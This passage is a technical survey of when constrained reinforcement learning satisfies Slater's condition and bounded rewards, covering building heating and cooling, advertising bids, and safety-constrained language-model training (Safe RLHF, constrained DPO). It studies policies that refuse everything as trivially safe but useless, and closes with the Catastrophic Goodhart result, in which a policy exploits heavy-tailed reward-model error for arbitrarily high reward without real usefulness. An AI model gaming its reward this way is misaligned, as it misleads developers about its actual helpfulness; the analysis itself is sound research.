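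A small budget means a small margin, but the multiplier stays moderate if small budgets also buy small rewards. The paper assumes that no action earns more than α times its cost, and it limits the price to the range from 0 to α. The general bound on the multiplier explains why this range is wide enough. The null action has no reward and no cost, and the best policy within a budget d earns at most αd, so

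λ* ≤ (αd − 0) / d = α.

If each dollar of advertising returns at most three dollars, the price never has to exceed 3, even for a budget of one dollar.

Businesses usually limit the money they actually spend, whereas a CMDP limits the expected total. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) replaces the limit on actual spending with a limit on expected cost. If withholding a promotion is free, the relaxed problem has a strictly feasible policy, but its optimal policy can still overspend in an unlucky week. A hard stop, such as the switch to the null action, can enforce the limit on actual spending.

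Some advertisers also set a target for the average price they pay per sale. With a target of $10, the cost is total spending minus $10 per sale, and the budget is zero. The usual fallback, to stop bidding, has a cost of exactly zero, so it is feasible but has no margin. A margin exists only if some bidding strategy keeps the average below $10. For example, a policy that buys 100 sales at $8 each has a cost of 800 − 1,000 = −200 dollars, which gives it a margin of $200.

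### Zero budgets

Now suppose that the cost is never negative and the budget is zero. Then every policy π has

V_c(π) ≥ 0 = d, so d − V_c(π) ≤ 0, and no margin ξ > 0 exists.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard if its budget equals the lowest cost that any run can have, which earlier work commonly takes to be zero, and soft if the budget is higher. No policy, however cautious, can satisfy a hard constraint with a margin. For example, if the budget is zero collisions, a car that never leaves the garage meets the constraint but cannot go below it.

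A zero budget on expected cost is also an almost-sure constraint, meaning that each run must satisfy it with probability 1, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, count damage in whole units and require that the total never exceed a tolerance Δ. To express this as a constraint on expected cost, they add the remaining tolerance to the state and assign a cost of 1 whenever damage occurs with no tolerance left. The expected total of this new cost must then equal zero.

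Even a generous tolerance therefore leaves no margin in Slater's sense. If a warehouse robot may bump into shelves three times per shift, the rewritten cost starts only with the fourth bump. A policy that never bumps into anything is three bumps below the limit, but it has a cost of zero against a budget of zero, the same as a policy that always bumps into shelves exactly three times.

An anytime constraint requires that the running total of costs stay within budget at every step, with certainty. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's fuel tank, since a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average. Avoiding dangerous states is a special case with costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 0, where the anytime and expected-cost constraints are equivalent. For other budgets they differ, and McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that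 are optimal under an expected-cost constraint can violate an anytime constraint by arbitrarily large amounts.

They also prove that a tiny change in the budget can make the best achievable reward jump. If a trip takes exactly 10 liters of fuel, a tank that holds 9.99 liters is too small. An expected-cost constraint with the same limit would still allow the trip almost every time, with occasional skipped trips to keep average fuel use within 9.99 liters.

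If the budget is zero and some policy meets it, there is no duality gap, but the multiplier has no upper bound, as in other finite problems without a strictly feasible policy. In a primal-dual method, the multiplier also can never decrease, because each update adds α V_c(π), which is never negative.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a heat pump that heats a house in Brussels. The cost at each step is the number of degrees by which the temperature lies outside a comfort range, and the budget is zero. An episode can start outside the range, and the house has no cooling, so no policy achieves zero cost. The problem therefore has no feasible policy, let alone a strictly feasible one.

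The researchers capped the multiplier at 100, and it ended at the cap in all ten training runs. The two learners with this multiplier used 30% and 33% more energy than similar learners with a multiplier fixed at 2, and their comfort violations were 11% and 43% lower. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in energy use depends on the chosen cap. An engineer who asks for zero violations in this situation is in effect choosing how heavily to penalize them by setting the cap, even though the cap looks like a technical detail.

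Liebeskind and colleagues note that a positive budget would let the multiplier settle but would change the specification. The budget would also have to be large enough. They measure violations in Kelvin-hours (one Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour). In their 14-day test episodes, the best controller averaged 3.8 Kelvin-hours of violations. It would have met a budget of 10 Kelvin-hours per episode with a margin of about 6, but no tested controller would have met a budget of 2.

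*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) reports on a controller that ran in an occupied home with a positive budget of this kind. The occupants' budget limits a running average of Kelvin-hours. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building and revises the plan at every step. The constraint has the same form as in safe reinforcement learning, although MPC is a different method. Violations stayed close to or below the budget.

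The way engineers define the cost can also hide a physical margin. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports a simulated heating and cooling policy that passes a formal safety check with a margin of 2.003°C. Suppose a controller always keeps every room 2°C inside its comfort range, but the cost counts only degrees outside the range. The controller's cost is then zero, so with a zero budget it has no margin in Slater's sense.

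For a limit on heat alone, the cost could instead be the temperature minus the limit, which is negative in a cool room. The same controller would then have a margin of 2°C at every step. But cool hours offset hot ones in a discounted total, so two hours at 2°C below the limit roughly cancel one hour at 4°C above it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* allows a separate constraint for each time step. This prevents hours from offsetting each other, but it still averages over different runs of the same hour.

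### Equalities and quality floors

In power grids, supply must equal demand plus losses at every moment, and an equality constraint like this never has a margin. Engineers can avoid the problem by building the balance into the environment. If the grid model computes the power flows that result from each choice of generator output, every policy satisfies the balance automatically, and the equality needs no multiplier. The remaining constraints are ranges, such as keeping voltage within 5% of its nominal value, and these can have a margin.

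The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes two designs for power networks that enforce operating ranges in software. One design clamps voltages to between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value, keeps generator outputs within their permitted ranges, and checks the flow on each line against the power-balance equations. The review describes its guarantees as deterministic, but they apply to the values the program computes, and the physical voltages match those values only as far as the network model is accurate.

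The other design uses a projection layer, which moves the program's output toward the permitted set. With this layer, the voltage still went outside its permitted range by up to 0.0104 times the nominal value, about a tenth of the range's width. According to the review, such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

Quality floors weaken the cautious-controller defense in a different way. A service may require that a new policy be no worse than the current one, π_0, on some measure of quality q:

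V_q(π) ≥ V_q(π_0).

The current policy is the obvious safe fallback, but it has zero margin because its own quality defines the quality floor. A positive margin exists only if some other policy has higher quality, and years of tuning may have left little to gain. Engineers also have to estimate the floor from data, and if the estimate is slightly too high, the current policy is infeasible.

Measurements from a house in Indiana illustrate how much the choice of limit matters. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two heating controllers there with an ordinary thermostat. It measures comfort by the predicted percentage of dissatisfied, a standard formula for estimating the share of people who would find the indoor conditions uncomfortable. With the thermostat, this averaged 7.3%, below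 the 10% that practitioners typically accept.

With a limit of 10%, the thermostat is strictly feasible, with a margin of 2.7 percentage points. With a limit of 7.3%, meaning "no less comfortable than before", it has no margin. No other controller could have a margin above 2.3 points under this limit, because the formula never gives less than 5%.

### Several constraints, and conditions that change

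Finding one policy with slack in every constraint is easy when the same behavior helps satisfy all of them. Zhan and colleagues limit the temperatures of the cold aisles and of the air leaving the cooling units, and more cooling lowers both.

Strict feasibility is harder to achieve when caution about one constraint makes another harder to meet. Suppose the two-action example also has a limit on delay, and the careful action takes one hour while the fast action takes no time. If the policy plays fast with probability p, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.9p and the expected delay is 1 − p hours. The cost budget is 0.2 and the delay budget is 0.9 hours.

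Always playing careful has a margin of 0.1 on cost, and always playing fast has a margin of 0.9 on delay, but each policy breaks the other limit. Only values of p between 0.1 and about 0.111 satisfy both. The best compromise, at p ≈ 0.105, has a margin of about 0.005 on each. An engineer who judged the joint margin from a separate cautious controller for each constraint would overestimate it by a factor of at least 19.

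A margin can also disappear after training. In the two-action example with d = 0.2, the margin falls to zero once wear or heavier traffic raises the cost of the careful action from 0.1 to 0.2. If the cost rises further, the problem becomes infeasible, even though the software and the budget have not changed.

The house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulate would be prone to this. They leave out the summer, when the house needs almost no heating. A heat pump that can only heat cannot prevent overheating, so a Kelvin-hour budget that leaves a wide margin in January might leave none in July. Data centers also change as operators move workloads and replace servers. Zhan and colleagues say that operators can collect new data and retrain their controller every few months. Retraining adapts the policy to the new conditions, but it cannot restore a margin if the equipment has become too weak for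 the load.

### What bounds the reward

Equipment limits bound most of the reward in heating and cooling. The reward used by Zhan and colleagues starts from a constant and subtracts terms for fan speed, valve opening and temperature. Fan speeds and valve openings range from 0 to 100%, so their terms have obvious limits. The penalty for a cold-aisle temperature T is

ln(1 + exp(T − 25)),

which is close to zero well below 25°C, 0.69 at the limit, and then grows by about 1 for each additional degree. The formula has no cap, so only the physical range of temperatures in the room bounds it.

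The assumption of bounded rewards holds, but the bound has to cover emergencies, so it can be far above the values typical of normal operation. The researchers divide each penalty by its average in the historical data. Suppose the formula uses degrees and the aisles normally stay 3°C below the limit. The scaled temperature penalty then averages 1, but it would reach about 103 if every sensor read 5°C above the limit.

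Rescaling data does not bound it either. Zhan and colleagues rescale temperatures so that 1°C becomes 0 and 40°C becomes 1, but a reading of 45°C would become 1.13. They also choose the constant in the reward so that the reward is positive for every historical record, but it might not be positive on a hotter day. To use a theorem for rewards between 0 and 1, an engineer would have to choose wider limits or clip extreme values, and clipping changes what the system optimizes.

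Subtracting the constraint cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier λ, widens the range further. In the heat pump simulation of Liebeskind and colleagues, energy use and comfort violations are both typically around 1 per step. When λ is at its cap of 100, one degree of discomfort counts as much as 100 typical steps of energy use. The original reward r and cost c have modest bounds, but the learner works with r − λc, whose range is about a hundred times as large.

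Money has no comparable physical limit. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as advertiser revenue minus a priced payout to users. The company can cap the payout because it sets the offers, but it does not control how much revenue an unusual user or a sudden rise in demand will bring. If it used the largest value in its records as the bound, a later customer could exceed it. Backlogs are another exception, because a queue can keep growing as long as demand exceeds capacity.

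### Deployments and field trials

Companies that use reinforcement learning in production usually keep the surrounding controller or optimizer and let the learner improve one component, according to Rawat. In Meta's advertising system, for example, the learner tunes the settings of an existing bidding controller. Meta uses the neural networks only during training and deploys the tuned controller. The surrounding system remains available as a fallback.

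Rawat also describes building-cooling trials with the equipment maker Trane that reduced energy use by 13% and 9%. The learner hands control back to the existing system when it finds no safe action. This sensible precaution suggests that the engineers did not count on a margin in every state.

Rawat argues that evidence of a deployment should include what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how the company measured the effects. Zhan and colleagues provide most of this. At first, the data center's operator let them control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in one room, with the old controllers running the rest. They later controlled 6 and then all 11. The learned policy sent commands directly to the units every five minutes.

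Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the new control system used 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy, with no temperature violations. The paper describes no automatic switch back to the old controllers.

The system subtracts a penalty with fixed weights and has no budget or adjustable multiplier, so Slater's condition played no role in its training. On a test bed with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, the researchers multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by 5 and by 10. The temperature stayed within the limit in all of these six-hour runs and energy use changed little, as one would expect if the limit could be met by a wide margin. Two other learned controllers exceeded the same limit on this test bed, so any such margin was not enough to make every controller safe.

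In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues ran their learned controller for a month and estimated energy savings of 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.4%. But the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the thermal conditions averaged 13.5%, above the customary limit of 10%, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, and when the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%.

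The thermostat's 7.3% had shown that a policy with a margin existed. But instead of a limit on discomfort, the learned controller had a charge of $3 for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature. At that rate, one degree too cold for a whole day would have cost $72, far more than the thermostat's electricity on a cold sample day, which cost about $14 at the price the researchers assumed. However, the controller used the charge only to adjust the internal weights it planned with, and these weights were still changing when the trial ended.

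The other controller in the study used MPC and revised its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours, choosing the lowest penalty that it predicted would keep dissatisfaction below 10%. It averaged 9.9% dissatisfaction and saved 18.1% of energy. The comparison is suggestive, but the two controllers ran in different winters and differed in other ways. A primal-dual method also adjusts a penalty until a limit holds, and this can work only if some penalty keeps the system within the limit.

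In online advertising, the published results focus on averages across many campaigns. *PRO-Bid* (2026) tested an automatic bidding system on a large e-commerce platform for seven days, against an existing system that also used reinforcement learning. The new system's inputs are each campaign's remaining budget, its spending rate, and its distance from its targets. It improved the rate at which campaigns met their constraints by 6.18%. The existing system was therefore missing some constraints, even though an advertiser can always stay within a spending budget by not bidding.

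The incentive system in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed multiplier for payouts, and separate controls outside the learned policy enforce the budget ceilings. The learner therefore does not have to find the right multiplier for a given budget, the task for which primal-dual theory needs a strict feasibility margin. Raising the multiplier shifted money toward users with a higher return.

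The table gives a judgment on whether each system meets each assumption. For systems without a formal budget, the judgment on strict feasibility depends on whether a reasonable limit would leave a margin.

| System | Cost and limit | Strictly feasible policy? | Bounded rewards? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling (Zhan and colleagues) | Fixed penalty on temperatures near or above 25°C; no budget | Yes for a limit on temperature; no for a zero budget on degrees above 25°C | Yes, through equipment and physical temperatures; the paper gives no numerical range | 14–21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy; no violations |
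| Building cooling by Trane (Rawat) | Safety limits on actions | Probably in most conditions; existing controls take over when no action is safe | Yes, through equipment limits | Energy savings of 13% and 9% |
| Home heating with reinforcement learning (Mulayim and colleagues) | $3 per degree-hour; no budget | Yes for the customary 10% limit; the thermostat achieves 7.3% | Yes, through heater power and indoor temperatures | 20.9% less energy; 13.5% predicted dissatisfied |
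| Home heating with MPC (*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*) | Running average of Kelvin-hours; the user sets the budget | Yes if the budget exceeds the lowest achievable violation | Yes, through heater power and indoor temperatures | Violations close to or below the budget |
| Advertising bids (*PRO-Bid*) | Campaign budgets and targets | Yes for budgets, by not bidding; for price targets, only if some strategy beats them | Not by any physical limit | Constraint compliance up 6.18% |
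| Advertising incentives (*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | Payouts at a fixed price; outside controls enforce ceilings | Yes, by offering nothing | Payouts yes, revenue not by any physical limit | Higher price shifted money to users with higher returns |

Margins are hard to compare between buildings because studies report comfort differently. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites one controller that changed comfort by less than 0.5°C, another that stayed within 1.2°C of the desired temperature, and a third that kept the predicted percentage of dissatisfied below 10%. None of these figures is the distance between the most cautious policy's cost and a budget, which a theorem about CMDPs would need.

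### Simulation benchmarks

Simulations let researchers measure margins that would be risky to explore in a real building, but their designers also choose the limits, starting conditions and weather. The zero-budget problem of Liebeskind and colleagues is infeasible partly because episodes can begin outside the comfort range. A real house can also be too cold when a controller takes over, but that happens once per installation, whereas in training it can happen at the start of every seven-day episode.

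The certified 2.003°C margin in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* also comes from a simulation. The policy with that margin reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control. The paper's largest energy saving, 27.6%, came from a different policy that the researchers did not certify, so the two figures don't show that a single controller can achieve both the margin and the saving.

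*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, describes how its developers plan to move a controller from simulation to production. They would first train the controller in simulation, along with guardrails that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits, and then test it on a small physical cooling system. Next they would run it in "shadow mode" in a real data center, where it computes decisions from live data while the old controller keeps operating the equipment. Shadow mode would let them measure how much margin the old controller leaves within the limits under current conditions, but not how much the new one would leave, because the new controller's decisions would not affect the temperatures.

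Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained offline because the company's engineers feared that a policy trained online could breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures. They used records from thousands of sensors, along with simulated conditions that the data centers had not yet experienced. Such a simulator can estimate whether a margin would hold in a hotter summer or under a heavier load, as long as its model of the building remains accurate under those conditions.

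## Whether language models trained under safety constraints meet the assumptions

Developers can train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness within a set limit. Papers that analyze this kind of training assume that rewards are bounded and that a strictly feasible policy exists. A model that refuses harmful requests is usually strictly feasible if harmfulness is the only constraint, but it may not be if the developer also limits refusals or requires a minimum level of helpfulness. The scores that learned models assign to responses are always finite, but no known bound on them is small enough to be useful.

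### Constrained training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the scores matters:

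Pr(annotators prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the prompt. Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, also asks annotators which response is more harmful and trains a cost model c(x, y) on the answers. The language model then has to

maximize V_r(π) − β KL(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

Here V_r and V_c are the average reward and cost over prompts and responses. The model makes one decision per prompt, and the whole response is the action, so there is no discounting. KL(π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new model favors responses that the reference model rarely gives. The weight β sets how much the divergence counts.

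The KL penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also yields a formula for the best policy at a given multiplier λ:

π_λ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β).

In principle, then, we only need to find λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a model safer without retraining it. The method finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts, which works because raising λ never raises the expected cost. It then samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

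### How the papers defend the assumptions

Chittepu and colleagues make both assumptions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) make them for several constraints at once in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They defend Slater's condition as standard and bounded rewards as common in the RLHF literature, but this is not evidence that a particular model satisfies either assumption.

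Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, argue that a strictly feasible policy plausibly exists because a language model could refuse to answer harmful questions, although it would be less helpful. Similarly, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, say that developers often know a strictly feasible policy in advance. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, say that a policy of refusing potentially unsafe requests is easy to obtain if usefulness can be ignored.

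The refusal argument supports the existence of a margin, but it does not supply the number that the theorem of Du and colleagues uses. Their method caps the multiplier λ at 2ρ, where ρ must be at least the usual upper bound on the multiplier, calculated for the refusing model. That bound depends on the best feasible objective, which nobody knows before training, so they tune ρ by experiment. In one version of the method, they fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4.

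### Refusal under a second constraint

The refusal argument works well for a single harmfulness constraint if the cost model scores refusals below the budget. For example, if refusals score −3 and the budget is 0, a model that refuses everything satisfies the constraint with a margin of 3.

But a model that refuses everything is useless, and developers usually want to rule it out. Wachi and colleagues criticize Safe RLHF for often producing harmless but unhelpful responses. Once a developer adds a limit on unhelpful responses, this model is no longer feasible, so it can't be the strictly feasible policy that the theorems require.

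A model that refuses selectively may still have a margin. Whether it does depends on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a developer can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 10% |
| Lenient | 10% | 2% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answer everything | 100% | 0% |

If both error rates must stay at or below 5%, neither setting is feasible, nor is any random mixture of the four policies. If both limits are 7%, using the cautious setting for about 47% of requests gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points on each error rate. A model that refuses every request has a margin of 7 points on harmful answers, almost six times as large.

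In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) tested a problem where they maximized a safety score subject to a constraint on helpfulness. Refusing to answer does not help satisfy that constraint.

### The zero point of the cost

A budget on expected cost is meaningful only if the cost scale has a meaningful zero, and comparisons between responses aren't enough to determine one. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding any number b(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the comparison probabilities don't change either.

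Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with costs −1 and 1. Annotators would pick the second as more harmful with probability σ(2), or about 88%. If the costs were 4 and 6, the probability would be the same, so we could not distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons. Yet with a budget of 0, the first case has a margin of 1, while the second has no feasible policy.

Safe RLHF solves this by also asking annotators whether each response is safe. As Liu and colleagues describe, the training of the cost model then pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero. Du and colleagues model the labels as

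Pr(annotator calls y unsafe) = σ(c(x, y)).

A cost of 0 means that annotators would call the response unsafe half the time, and a cost of −3 means they would do so about 5% of the time. Because safe responses have negative costs, a policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero. This is impossible with the zero budgets on collisions or discomfort, where the cost is never negative.

The drawback is that safe responses can now offset harmful ones. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful requests, answering them costs 5, and every other response costs −3. A model that answers every harmful request has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.2, so it is strictly feasible with a margin of 2.2. The margin therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model.

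Another solution is to set the limit relative to the reference model, for example by requiring V_c(π) ≤ V_c(π_ref) − Δ. The unknown numbers b(x) cancel, so comparisons are enough. But Latham and Moharrami note that this is a different constraint. A developer who requires a given improvement on the reference model does not learn whether the result is safe enough. The reference model itself has no margin even when Δ = 0, just as a current service has none when its own quality sets the floor.

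### Computing a margin from comparisons

Latham and Moharrami also show how to check Slater's condition from data instead of assuming it. They write the constraint as a minimum for a second reward. In terms of cost, their method works as follows:

1. Fit a cost model ĉ to the comparisons. The cost has to be a linear function of known features of the prompt and response, with a coefficient vector of length at most B.
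2. For each prompt, pick the response with the lowest estimated cost. No policy has a lower estimated cost than this policy, π̃.
3. Compute an error limit b(π̃) for its estimated cost. The limit is large if the policy relies on features that rarely differed between the responses that annotators compared.
4. Subtract both from the budget:

ξ_cert = d − (estimated cost of π̃) − b(π̃).

If ξ_cert is positive, then with high probability Slater's condition holds with a margin of at least ξ_cert. For example, with a budget of 0, an estimated cost of −0.5 and an error limit of 0.2, ξ_cert is 0.3. With an error limit of 0.6, ξ_cert is −0.1, which shows neither that Slater's condition holds nor that the problem is infeasible. The error limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so reducing it from 0.6 to 0.2 takes about nine times as many comparisons.

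The certificate is valid even though the same data determine both the policy and its estimated cost, because one confidence region for the coefficients covers all policies at once. For a single constraint, a more conservative algorithm tightens the budget by the estimation error and returns a policy that meets the original budget with high probability. It is certain to find such a policy if the true margin is more than twice the error. If it can't certify a margin on the tightened problem, it stops without returning a policy.

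All this assumes that the linear model is correct. A linear layer on top of a frozen neural network matches the formal description, but fitting such a layer does not show that the true cost is linear in those features. The guarantee also covers only the prompt distribution used in the analysis.

Their experiment suggests that the certificate is still far from practical use. It used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of responses with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. The policy had to choose between the two responses in each pair. The reference policy averaged −0.887 for helpfulness, and Latham and Moharrami set the minimum at −0.647, which was 70% of the way from the reference to the most helpful choice. The most helpful choice must therefore have scored about −0.545, which exceeds the minimum by an estimated margin of 0.10. The margin was guaranteed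 because they set the minimum below a score that they knew some policy could reach.

The basic formula for the error limit contains a factor of about e^(2B). The larger of the two fitted coefficient vectors had a length of about 116, and with B = 116 the formula gives a value so large that only the trivial limit of 2B = 232 remains. That is more than 2,000 times the estimated margin.

The learned policy did well on the estimated scores. It missed the helpfulness minimum by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data. Its average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores came from the fitted models, so they do not measure how people would have judged the responses.

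### Margins in released models

Research groups have released several language models trained under safety constraints. Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v3 come from Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier during training. Wachi and colleagues released models that they trained first for helpfulness and then for safety, with a multiplier chosen beforehand. These models are small by current standards. Beaver-v1, for example, started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

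Liu and colleagues scored Beaver-v1 and their own models on 2,000 test prompts, with five responses to each. The budget was 0. Their baselines included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 | None |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | None |
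| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 0.58 |

On this scale, three of the five models in the table are strictly feasible, which is better evidence for Slater's condition than a hypothetical model that refuses. If a second constraint required the model to be at least as helpful as the one with supervised training only, Beaver-v1 would fail by 1.39. Constrained DPO with λ = 1 would pass with a margin of 1.12 on reward and 9.47 on cost. If the minimum reward were 5, none of the five models, nor any random mixture of them, would be feasible, though a better training method might still find a feasible model.

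The cost varies widely between responses. For constrained DPO with λ = 0.4, the average cost is −0.58 and the reported spread is 16.70. If this spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of the responses have a positive cost, which marks them as unsafe. Under the same assumptions, the share for Beaver-v1, with a spread of 10.14, is about 13%.

Du and colleagues later compared their own models with Beaver-v3 and several other openly available models. Beaver-v3 had the best scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, although its training method has no theoretical guarantee. Their models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

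### A budget of zero harm

A developer might want a model that is never harmful, rather than one whose average cost is below zero. Du and colleagues start with a strict constraint that every possible response must stay within the budget. They replace it with a limit on expected cost because the strict version is hard to solve with neural networks.

A small example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability. The harmful one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. The KL weight β is 0.1 and the budget is 0. The formula for the best policy then gives a probability of harm of

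p(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(10(λ − 1))).

The harm probability p is positive for every finite multiplier λ. Solving for λ gives λ = 1 + 0.1 ln((1 − p)/p), so λ must be about 1.69 for a harm probability of 0.001 and about 2.38 for one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction in p adds about 0.23 to λ.

The only feasible policy never gives the harmful response. Its reward is 0 and its KL divergence is ln 2, so the objective is −0.1 ln 2, or about −0.069. The dual function D(λ) approaches this value as λ grows but never reaches it, so the duality gap is zero but no finite multiplier is optimal.

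Feasible CMDPs with finitely many states and actions always have a finite optimal multiplier, but here the KL penalty makes the objective curved. As the probability p of the harmful response rises from 0, the penalty initially falls at an infinite rate, which no finite multiplier can offset. Without the penalty, any λ above 1 would eliminate the harmful response.

The practical damage is limited because harm falls exponentially as λ rises. With exact updates and a step size of 0.1, a primal-dual method would reach a harm probability of about one in a million after a million rounds. Chittepu and colleagues note that the best multiplier need not be finite when its range is unlimited, so they search only up to a maximum. Setting that maximum too low would leave the harm probability higher. In the example, it would be 0.67% with a maximum of 1.5.

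Allowing a little harm restores the margin. With a harm budget of 0.001, the harmless policy has a margin of 0.001 and the optimal multiplier is 1.69. But Latham and Moharrami's upper bound on the multiplier, calculated from this margin and the best objective value achievable without any constraint, is 1,000.

Language models choose each word fragment with a softmax function, which gives every option a positive probability. If any possible response has a positive cost and none has a negative cost, the model's expected cost is always above zero. A constraint that requires zero expected cost is then infeasible for the models that developers can train, even though a policy that never gave the costly responses would satisfy it.

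### Learned scores and their limits

Some rewards for language models have bounds that the developer knows before training. For example, the reward might be 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The tests can misjudge whether a program is good, but an error can add at most 1 to the reward.

The bounded-rewards assumption holds for scores from a learned model when the language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length, because there are then finitely many possible responses and at least one has the highest score. But there are far too many responses to check, and the highest score in a sample can be well below the true maximum. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment, average scores were between about −2 and −0.5, while the coefficient length guaranteed only that scores stayed between −116 and 116.

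A loose bound is especially harmful when the scores come from comparisons. If two responses' scores differ by 20, annotators choose the less favored one only about twice in a billion comparisons, so their choices make a difference of 20 almost impossible to distinguish from one of 30. For this reason, the error terms in Du and colleagues' theorem contain the factor e^C + e^(−C) + 2, where C is the bound on the cost. This factor is about 22,000 for C = 10 and about 485 million for C = 20. The costs in Liu and colleagues' table have spreads of 10 to 20, so even a bound of 20 would not cover all their models' responses.

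Du and colleagues' proof also restricts the search to models whose implied rewards and costs stay within the limits. They say developers can omit this restriction in practice. The trained model may then violate an assumption of the theorem.

Human labels can produce infinite cost estimates. The algorithm asks annotators several times whether a response is safe and converts the share of "unsafe" answers into a cost with the inverse of σ. If everyone answers "safe", the share is 0 and the formula gives minus infinity. For a response with a true cost of −3, ten annotators would all answer "safe" about 62% of the time. An implementation needs to clip the estimate or collect many more labels. Du and colleagues used a learned cost model instead in their experiments.

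Li and colleagues' method has a parameter that slows each update, which they suggest setting to 3√m · R_max, where m is the number of constraints and R_max is the largest absolute reward. Using a reward bound of 100 when 10 would be enough therefore makes the updates about ten times as cautious.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A reward model can have a finite maximum and still give extreme scores often enough to cause problems. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the learned reward into true usefulness and error. They proved that if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When the error causes the heavy tail, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

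The proof constructs a new policy by shifting a small amount of probability to responses with very high rewards. For a large threshold t, the new policy gives responses with rewards above t a total probability of 10/t, which raises the expected reward by about 10 or more. With a heavy tail, these responses are common enough under the reference model that the shift adds little KL divergence. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, with a lighter one, where that probability is e^(−t).

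| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, lighter tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward is unbounded but the cost is bounded, a safety budget does not keep the expected reward finite. Adding a tiny probability of extreme responses to a strictly feasible policy would use up almost none of its safety margin, but could increase the expected reward without limit. The dual function would then be infinite for every multiplier, so the usual bound on the multiplier would not restrict it.

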